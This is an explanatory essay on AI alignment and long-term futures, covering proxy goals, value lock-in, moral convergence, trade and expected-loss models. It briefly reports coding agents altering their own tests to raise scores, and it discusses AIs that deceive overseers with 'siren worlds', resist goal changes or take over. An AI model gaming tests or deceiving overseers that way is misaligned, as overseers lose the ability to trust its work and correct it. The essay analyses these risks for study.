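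The usual reply is that producing a typical example is much easier than finding the best one by some measure. A language model can write a sensible essay, but the essay to which it assigns the highest probability may be a single word, or one word repeated many times. An AI that looks for whatever gets the highest reward will concentrate on unusual cases, where its trainers gave it few examples and its errors are likely to be largest.

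Knowing what people value is also different from pursuing it. The AI in the story would have answered every question about human values correctly and still sent the men to Mars. Accurate answers to moral questions therefore show that a system has learned something about human values, but not that it has adopted them. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that altered the tests of their own code to improve their scores. Those agents scored well but failed at the task, though we can't infer from this how they would handle wider questions about how people should live.

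Marklund and colleagues ask how much a learned goal would have to contain to be safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which reward an AI for the outcomes it brings about rather than for the actions it takes. With such an objective, people can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but the AI may choose methods they would never have allowed. They measure the information that the proxy contains about people's real preferences in bits, and compare two extremes:

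- The contemporary value is the best result anyone can expect from a system that knows nothing about the world or about people's preferences. A robot like this falls over and lies there, so people keep roughly what they already had.
- The primordial value is the best result anyone can expect from a very capable system whose goal has nothing to do with people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues take this to be close to zero, because the system would rearrange the world for its own purposes.

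They call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold V between these two levels. Let q be the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. Let a be the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits:

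(1/a) × [V × log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The 1/a is there because the AI may be unable to achieve the outcome that people described, in which case it needs another, and perhaps millions more. The limit applies however people convey their preferences. If the AI learns from human choices, for example, the record of those choices has to contain at least as many bits as the proxy needs.

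The size of the proxy depends heavily on the assumptions. If, for illustration, V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that people might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. With V at 0.5, the formula gives a terabyte for one outcome only if q is about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

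The formula also assumes that the AI can't generalise, so if it learns that one future is good, it learns nothing about another that differs by a single blade of grass. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement may hardly change. But their argument assumes that every outcome in a group is equally easy to achieve. That seems unlikely for a broad group, such as all the futures in which people are alive and free, because an AI that can't achieve one of them may well be able to achieve another. If it could reach some good group half the time, the same invented numbers would give a requirement of only 8 bits. Meeting that requirement wouldn't guarantee safety, because the formula gives only a minimum.

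The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust a fixed goal that covers only a few of the things people care about. It doesn't show how close today's learned goals are to being safe, which depends on how well the systems generalise and whether they adopt what they learn.

A disappointing future might not be catastrophic in this sense, because the threshold is no higher than what people could have without the AI. If the forecast in Yudkowsky's story is right, the settlers' future would not count as a catastrophe, however far it fell short of what the AI could have done. The catastrophes in the model are mostly worthless worlds rather than hellish ones, but Marklund and colleagues note that much worse results are possible, for instance from an AI that pursued the exact opposite of what people want.

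### Futures that only look good

Inspecting possible futures and choosing the one that looks best could still lead to a bad one, as a thought experiment about "siren worlds" shows. Suppose people ask an AI to design a future for their approval, but the AI has other aims. It could design a siren world, which looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but really serves the AI. People could also choose badly without being deceived, because among a huge number of possible futures, a few "marketing worlds" will happen to look far better than they are. The harder people search for the most attractive future, the more likely they are to find one of these.

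Suppose one future in a million is acceptable, and one in a trillion is a marketing world that looks better than any acceptable future. If people inspect ten million futures at random, they will find about ten acceptable ones, and the chance that a marketing world is among them is only 1 in 100,000. If they inspect a quadrillion, they will find about a billion acceptable futures and a thousand marketing worlds. Whoever then picks the most attractive future will get a marketing world, so the wider search leads to a worse choice even though it finds many more acceptable futures. Karnofsky's survey compared only a few descriptions of utopia, so this risk was small.

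One reader objected that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Some futures look good and are bad, but that doesn't show that futures that look extremely good are worse on average than the rest. The reader is right that the numbers alone aren't enough to decide this. If being good were the easiest way for a future to look good, a more demanding search would find better futures.

The argument holds only if there is a trade-off between what people can see and what they can't. Raising standards at first rules out obviously bad futures, but past some point a future can look better only by taking resources from things nobody checks. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does this to the attributes missing from its proxy. For example, an inspector who could see people's comfort but not their self-direction would give the highest score to a world with no self-direction.

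This also limits how far consent can protect people. If the AI in the story had asked the men before it moved them, most would presumably have refused, and its plan would have failed. An AI that needed their approval might have shown them a typical day on Mars ten years later, with good food, ageless bodies and devoted companions, and left out the separation. Its ban on lying might not have prevented this if everything it showed them was true. So consent protects people much better when they can choose what to examine and can change their minds later.

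### Optimising less and asking again

An incomplete goal can still be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too far. Suppose the value of a world is its comfort multiplied by its self-direction, and each unit of comfort gained takes away one unit of self-direction. A world with 2 units of comfort and 8 of self-direction is worth 16, or 64 per cent of the best possible. An AI that maximises comfort will improve this world until it has 5 units of each, and then make it worse, though anyone measuring only comfort would still see progress. With 8 units of comfort the world is worth 16 again, and with 9 it is worth less than at the start.

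Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can give about their preferences, optimising some proxy by some limited amount improves on the current value. The proof assumes that among starting policies that look equally good, some are better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping an AI's behaviour close to that of an earlier version, or by stopping its training early. But the theorem shows only that a right amount exists, and people would still have to find it. Limiting an AI's capabilities also reduces the good it can do, so too much caution could lead to a disappointing future too.

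Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could instead keep changing the proxy. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. People would have to switch such a robot off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, people can guarantee some improvement by making the proxy out of the attributes that currently matter most. In the comfort example, they would start with comfort and stop when the world reached 5 and 5, since more of either would then make things worse.

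People could also require the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it is. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, because nothing else would have changed. This is very hard to do without a complete list of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot would eventually reach the best possible state if it met this requirement, if it accepted regular changes to its proxy, and if people always chose the right attributes to trade against each other.

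Steady improvement is guaranteed only if people can respond before the robot has changed the world very much and the robot does not stop them from adjusting its goal. The AI in the story matured in about three hours, and it had already divided humanity between two worlds by the time enough people had asked it to die.

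## Whether wrong values would become permanent or be corrected

The settlers on Mars can still undo what the AI did to them because the AI has left. If it had stayed to defend its arrangement, they might never have had the chance. How long a mistake lasts depends on what keeps it in place and on whether the people living with it come to see it as a mistake.

### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. By this definition, values are locked in if powerful people or AI systems might once have adopted many different ones but will now almost certainly keep to a much smaller set. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers this definition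 to one that counts values as locked in only when nobody can change them. He argues that the narrower definition leaves out some of the most important cases, in which powerful people could change their society but never choose to.

By this standard, the separation of men and women in Yudkowsky's story may already be locked in, because few of the settlers are likely to want to reunite.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first guess from one that thinks for centuries and then rarely changes its mind. Lock-in can also be good, since people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from fixing bad values in place later.

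### How values could last

Past rulers could not record their wishes in full, and they died, depended on human supporters and had foreign enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all these limits.

Writing preserves only a few of a person's views. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a copy of a human brain or an AI that had studied its makers' wishes in detail.

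Copying errors need not build up either. If an institution keeps several copies of its data and uses whatever most of them agree on, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven about 4 times in 10 billion. The copies have to be far apart, because a meteor could destroy every computer in a building at once.

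Storing an AI perfectly doesn't stop its goals from changing as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, so new experiences can alter them, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start fresh copies of its original AI for each hard case, describe the case differently to each copy, and let the copies compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

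If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or even end philosophy. Values that couldn't withstand scrutiny might then last for millions of years because nobody scrutinised them. These safeguards can't easily prevent corruption without also preventing moral progress, since both move a mind away from its original values.

An institution would also have to defend its values. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and builds all its military and police robots to obey that constitution. The robots would watch for attempts to build disloyal machines. Many coups succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside, and these robots would do neither.

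Death would no longer force a change of leadership. MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who copies his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Evidence is mixed on how much difference this would make. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. So immortality would probably do little to keep a dictator in power if he still depended on human supporters.

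Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill thinks that citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would be more likely to support their dictator sincerely, because someone had designed them to, than to hate the regime secretly. The regime would then not need to spy on them. People more often picture a dictatorship like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where most of the population secretly hates the regime. New generations often bring new values, but this could stop even without a dictator if people everywhere gave their children, or the AI systems they built, the moral opinions of the day.

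### How short-term power could become permanent

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Invented figures can illustrate how much the doubling matters. A government with a 10 per cent risk of losing power every decade has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 10 per cent risk is instead spread over one decade, then the next two, then the next four, and so on, the government has a 17 per cent chance of lasting more than a million years. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, it has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming more secure over time, which few past rulers managed for long.

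Settling space could make an early distribution of power permanent even if nobody ruled the world. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely. They might trade it or give it away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Even an auction would favour whoever was richest when settlement began. MacAskill thinks that launching small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would use only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

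### Competition, drift and revolt

History seems to count against wrong values becoming permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. As long as rival societies exist, they can defeat a regime or show its people a better way to live.

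Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that outside pressure would disappear if one coalition became dominant. Their main claim is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. MacAskill thinks rapid progress in AI will probably make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because even a small lead would grow quickly. If he is wrong, and no stable balance of power forms, competition could keep the future open for much longer.

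Competition wouldn't necessarily correct bad values. It would favour whichever values helped a society to grow or win wars, and these might be worse than the ones they replaced.

It is harder to know whether an AI's values would drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up all progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

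An army of loyal machines would make revolt very difficult, but the machines will be loyal only if someone solves the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if nobody does, the most likely result would be a world controlled by misaligned AI, rather than one in which humans carried on as before.

Even if people could lock in their values, they might not want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change. MacAskill thinks that at least some would. People have used mass violence to suppress rival beliefs before. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. Rulers who could live for ever would also have a selfish reason to keep their power. A democrat might think it reckless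 to leave a fascist takeover possible.

Another argument for lock-in is that anything with a fixed chance of happening each year will eventually happen. If the chance of entering a stable state were 0.1 per cent a year, a society would have a 63 per cent chance of entering one within a thousand years. But if the chance of leaving were also 0.1 per cent a year, the society would spend about half its time outside such states in the long run. So the argument works only if some states are almost impossible to leave, which is the claim in dispute.

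People who doubt that we can influence the distant future often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill thinks even extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle the region. On those figures, the chance that the region would stay empty is at most about 25 per cent. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lived there, and anyone who thinks that matters is already judging which values should last.

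### Whether reflection would bring people together

Even if people are free to change course, they may not agree on where to go. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people could reach a eutopia on purpose, even if very few possible futures qualify.

The most direct route would be for most powerful people to discover the correct moral view and act on it. They would need to want whatever is best, even if it turned out very different from what they expected. Someone who would still want to help the poor after learning that something else was better doesn't meet this condition. Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people have this motive.

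They reject several reasons for optimism. One is that people with very different beliefs already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Some agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

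Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, whatever direction they chose, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison holds only if reflection takes people in different directions. If good arguments lead everyone towards the same views, more reflection will bring people closer together.

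Moral progress is another reason for hope, but it may look like progress only because people tend to judge the past by the values they grew up with, and even real progress may not continue. Campaigns against slavery and discrimination succeeded partly because the victims could protest, go on strike and persuade others. Chickens and people who never come into existence can't do this. Digital minds might not complain either if someone designed them to enjoy serving others. These are also the subjects on which common-sense utopia could go wrong without its residents noticing.

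AI advisers could help people correct factual mistakes and poor reasoning, and might even show them what they would believe after millions of years of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people would follow this advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to build AI that does what users ask than AI that questions what they want. Some of the AI's conclusions might also be too strange to accept, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would struggle to see why online privacy matters.

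Wealth might make people more generous, since most people can enjoy only so much of it. So far the evidence is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, that would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of it. Some selfish desires, such as collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to oneself, also have no obvious limit.

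Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it don't care, or people may avoid learning it in case it persuades them to act against their interests. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions and think in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

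This argument is strong if a good future has to match the correct values almost exactly. On an easygoing view, a rough match would be enough, and people already agree that hunger, violence and discrimination are bad.

### Whether people who disagree could trade

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups competing for power may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. For example, if two equally strong groups fight over some resources and destroy a fifth of them, each can expect to get 40 per cent of the original amount. If they divided the resources equally instead, each would get 50 per cent.

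Groups can do even better if they want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would then have a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

People with different values can also share the same resources. Hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members were both blissful and wise. AI could make such deals easier by finding them quickly and enforcing contracts that neither side could break.

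But trade doesn't help much if each side wants as many resources as possible and has its own exact use for them. Two people who want to devote the universe to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The result then depends on what share of resources each group starts with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a million were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100,000 of the people whose desires grow in proportion to resources. If those people divided the universe equally and couldn't usefully trade, altruists would control only that fraction of it, even if they all held the correct view. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, the same rough guess would give altruists a tenth.

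Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless Bob gives her his resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he gives in or not. The people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

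The table shows how likely Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is to lead to a mostly-great future, assuming that some people hold the correct view and can bargain with everyone else.

| Correct view of value | If people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, applied after subtracting bad things from good, with neither weighted much more heavily | Likely | Likely |
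| The same, but bad things count for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Separate limits for good and bad things, or no limit on the bad | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction | Likely |
| No upper limit | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is easy to combine with others | Unlikely |
| No upper limit, and bad things count for much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column's entry for the view with separate limits seems too optimistic. On that view, a few star systems full of suffering can ruin an otherwise excellent civilisation, and people could cause that much suffering through neglect or cruelty without threatening anyone.

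Trade could fail in other ways. If only a few people have power, perhaps none of them will hold the correct view. A majority could ban what a minority values most. The timing of a deal may also matter. People today might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies as well.

For trade to produce the best outcome, somebody also has to want that outcome. Humanity became rich without anyone aiming to enrich the whole world, but self-interest may not produce a eutopia in the same way. People who buy and sell for their own benefit have no reason to create happy strangers, and they may create miserable digital servants if that suits them.

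### A bad ruler with time to think

A single ruler would have nobody to trade with and no need to listen to critics. Yet *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay on an online forum, argues that even a wicked ruler's considered values might be tolerable. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", here means what a person would want if they were wiser and could learn any fact they wished. Putin is the essay's example of someone many readers think is evil.

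The writer thinks dictators do much of their harm because they have to buy off allies and crush rivals to stay in power. A ruler whose power was secure would still have friends, people he loved and a human sense of beauty, and he would probably want a world full of happy people. He might torture his enemies for ever, but a person has thousands of enemies at most. That would be terrible for them, but it would outweigh a vast flourishing civilisation only if he created new victims to torture on a similar scale. The writer thinks few people would want to do that, and is at least 90 per cent confident that this particular ruler wouldn't.

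The writer also doubts that a ruler would cause enormous suffering by accident. For example, the most efficient way to make meat would be a factory that grew muscle and fat, without a cow that could suffer. Perhaps any mind built purely to serve or admire a ruler would also be unable to suffer.

Several commenters disagreed. One said that many people enjoy terrorising others, and that terrorising a mind that couldn't suffer might not satisfy them. A religious zealot who lost his belief in God might still want sinners to burn in hell, because that had become his idea of justice. This commenter thought that giving Putin control of AGI would be worse on average than extinction. A very selfish ruler might not create a huge civilisation, but save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. There would then be too little happiness elsewhere to make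 up for the cruelty. The writer replied that most people want children and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe.

The essay compares the ruler's future mainly with an empty universe or one run by an AI with inhuman values. The ruler's future could be much better than either and still be disappointing, and on a linear view it would almost certainly score close to zero.

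The argument also concerns what a ruler would want after careful reflection, but nobody could make him reflect. MacAskill worries that people will be able to edit their own minds. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, or to obey a teacher and always want to obey that teacher. If aligned AI protected this choice, later evidence and arguments might never reach him. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

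The writer argues that fanatics rarely win power, because competing for it requires a mind that works well. But fanatics have held power before. MacAskill's examples of purges include Pol Pot, who abolished religion in Cambodia and told his followers to purify their own party. AI could also remove many of the practical problems that might otherwise bring fanatics down.

Ordinary people could also stop reflecting. MacAskill expects social pressure to make some people permanently abhor whatever opinions their community condemns. Another writer on AI alignment argues that most people use morality to gain status within their group and never suspect that they are confused about morality. This writer says part of them fears many futures with aligned AI more than one in which a misaligned AI simply wipes out life.

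In reply, a commenter suggested that AI could at least give everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they liked. Nobody could copy existing people into their utopia without those people's consent, though some owners might create low-status people to dominate. The commenter still thought this far better than extinction. The worried writer granted that a utilitarian would agree, but said the result would be almost indistinguishable from extinction on a linear scale.

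### Whether AI is already narrowing opinion

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examine people's use of chatbots for an early form of lock-in. A language model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users. Developers then train new models on what those users write or prefer. Users may take the chatbot's answer as independent support for their opinion, although it partly reflects what they and others had already said.

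Their mathematical model contains one AI and a group of people who are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs with its own and reports the result to everyone, and the cycle repeats. Nobody corrects for counting the same evidence more than once.

The outcome depends on the number of people times the AI's trust in each person times each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief full weight. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is at most 1, but the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to exceed 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, and the group settled on a wrong number in all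 of them.

In this model, "false" means only "not exactly right", so the theorem doesn't show that the error will be large. The condition also doesn't necessarily hold for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual opinion less as a group gets bigger. They also mention forces the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

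Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play the people. Another copy played an expert authority that secretly got its views from the group. The copies discussed four opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One was that the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The group was initially split into two camps on this opinion, but after 200 rounds nearly all the copies held the same view. This shows how a feedback loop can make opinions converge, but Qiu and colleagues built the loop into the simulation and told the copies how much to trust the authority. Real people also talk to each other and have other sources of information.

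The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. Qiu and colleagues report that the range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and that the drops lasted. But in some cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users or change what people ask for, so the timing alone doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became narrower.

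None of this is close to permanent value lock-in. People who give similar answers today can disagree later, and nobody has stored their present opinions in an AI that will enforce them. People can also use the same phrases and still vote for different parties. Narrowing would become much more serious if it reduced the range of moral views just before someone built such an AI, because the lost views might then have no supporters left to argue or bargain for them.

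## How to estimate the risk

People who agree on the probability of each future can still rank the risks differently, because expected loss also depends on how bad each future would be. On Forethought's scale, the loss is 1 for extinction, 1 − m for a disappointing future worth m, and 1 + d for a terrible future worth −d.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a disappointing future, a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance of a terrible future and a 28 per cent chance of the best feasible future. The last three columns show the expected losses for different values of m and d.

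| Future | Probability | m = 0.1, d = 1 | m = 0.8, d = 1 | m = 0.1, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 60% | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Terrible | 2% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.02 |

With m at 0.1 and d at 1, the disappointing future causes most of the expected loss, although it is the least severe of the three. People who accept the same probabilities can reach different results because they value the futures differently. An easygoing liberal who set m at 0.8 would cut the disappointing future's expected loss to 0.12, only slightly more than that of extinction. For someone who thought the terrible future was a hundred times as bad as the best one is good, a 2 per cent chance of it would outweigh everything else.

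The terrible future has the largest expected loss once d is above 26 if m is 0.1, or above 5 if m is 0.8.

Expected loss can mislead when deciding what to prevent. It measures the gain from replacing a future with the best feasible one, but preventing extinction only replaces it with one of the other possible futures. With m at 0.1 and d at 1, the futures without extinction are worth about 0.36 on average. If their relative chances stayed the same, removing the risk of extinction would gain about 0.04, rather than its expected loss of 0.10. With d at 100, the average is about −1.8, so preventing extinction would make the expected outcome worse.

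### Early guesses

In 2022, a writer on AI alignment published seven classes of outcome and guessed how likely each was in several scenarios. In one scenario, humanity never builds superintelligent AI or greatly enhances human intelligence, and no aliens take over. The table converts the writer's odds to percentages.

| Class | What it means | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95 per cent of the future's potential value | 14% |
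| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary humans | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse still but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
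| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible | About 0% |

The writer didn't expect this scenario. They thought humanity would build superintelligent AI, which by default would kill everyone and leave a worthless universe. They also gave four-to-one odds that humanity without superintelligence would eventually lose control to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. They described all these numbers as rough and unstable, with no model behind them, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

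The classes alone don't determine the expected loss because "weak utopia" covers such a wide range. If a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak one is worth 0.9 and everything else is worth 0, the expected value in this scenario is about 0.75. If a weak utopia is worth only 0.01, the expected value is about 0.14.

In another online discussion, a utilitarian described a future with superintelligent AI and 10 billion happy people around every reachable star, and called it "mediocre". The utilitarian roughly calculated that an AI that used all available energy to produce good experiences would create at least 10<sup>15</sup> times as much value. One reader thought the "mediocre" future sounded like a big win.

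Someone else in that discussion pointed out that the classes in a different list of outcomes overlapped. The list defined utopias, dystopias and "middling worlds" by how good they were, but had a separate class for worlds run by misaligned AI. Such a world could be good, bad or middling, so adding up the classes could count the same future twice.

### Surviving times flourishing

More recent estimates use broader categories. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive a model in which the future's value is roughly surviving (S) multiplied by flourishing (F).

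They calculate the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century (S) times the value expected if it does (F), plus the chance that it doesn't survive times the value expected if it doesn't. The second term is negligible because they count any future with a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero as not surviving. Humanity would also have to survive later centuries, but they assume that nobody can affect the chance of that today. Including this chance would multiply the value of every option by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged, so they omit it and use S × F.

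MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates the model with an S of 80 per cent and an F of 10 per cent, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as the best feasible one if we survive would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as valuable as removing every risk to survival.

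The ratio between the two gains depends heavily on the estimates:

| S | F | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider this whole range reasonable and settle on a ratio of roughly 100.

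They also think that people who prevent a catastrophe may be saving a worse future than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The expected F is then only 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth at the average F.

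The link could also go the other way. If the same amount of computing power can do far more than people realise, dangerous AI could arrive sooner, but the same resources could support a much better future. Someone who prevented an AI takeover would then be more likely to have saved a valuable future. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker, but consider that debatable.

Aliens would lower F, because some of what humanity achieved would only replace what the aliens would have done. Suppose that, if humanity didn't exist, aliens would use half of the resources humanity would have used, and use them equally well. Suppose also that the two civilisations would share the disputed resources evenly if they met. By MacAskill and Trammell's formula, an F of 10 per cent would then fall to about 7.7 per cent.

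F averages disappointing and terrible futures together, so the model can't show which are the larger problem. An F of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that there is a 55 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 45 per cent chance of one worth −1. In the first case people should worry about mediocrity, and in the second about terrible futures. MacAskill's argument for working on flourishing therefore includes preventing vast suffering, although the "Better Futures" series is mostly about making good futures better.

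### Whether the future is all or nothing

An average of 10 per cent could also come from futures that are nearly all either worthless or excellent. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who expect superintelligent AI think outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing", depending on whether the AI is aligned. If they are right, a disappointing future is very unlikely, and the 60 per cent chance it has in the worked example is far too high.

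This view would support a rule that Bostrom named "maxipok". It tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is an argument against making this the only priority. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The letter x marks the outcome with the action, and b marks the outcome without it. The part before the plus sign is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from improving the future if people avoid one.

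Forethought imagines a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without that government would be worth 1, removing the risk gains 0.01 and the authoritarian control loses 0.05. The world government would therefore do more harm than good, but someone following maxipok would choose it.

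Such cases can't arise if every future is either near zero in value or very good, whatever people do. Forethought calls this claim about futures Dichotomy and considers three reasons to believe it.

One possibility is that decent civilisations might all improve until they are nearly ideal. Any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would then go on to achieve at least 90 per cent. Forethought replies that even an immortal dictator who knew what was good might not pursue it. Wealth wouldn't necessarily make people generous either, because some selfish desires can't be satisfied for everyone at once. If everyone wants to be the richest person alive, at most one of them can succeed.

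A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the same argument, defended convergence more carefully. People who want to do whatever is best should revise their beliefs as they share evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that they would end up with similar views. Their futures could then be alike even if those views were wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to people with fixed aims, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows.

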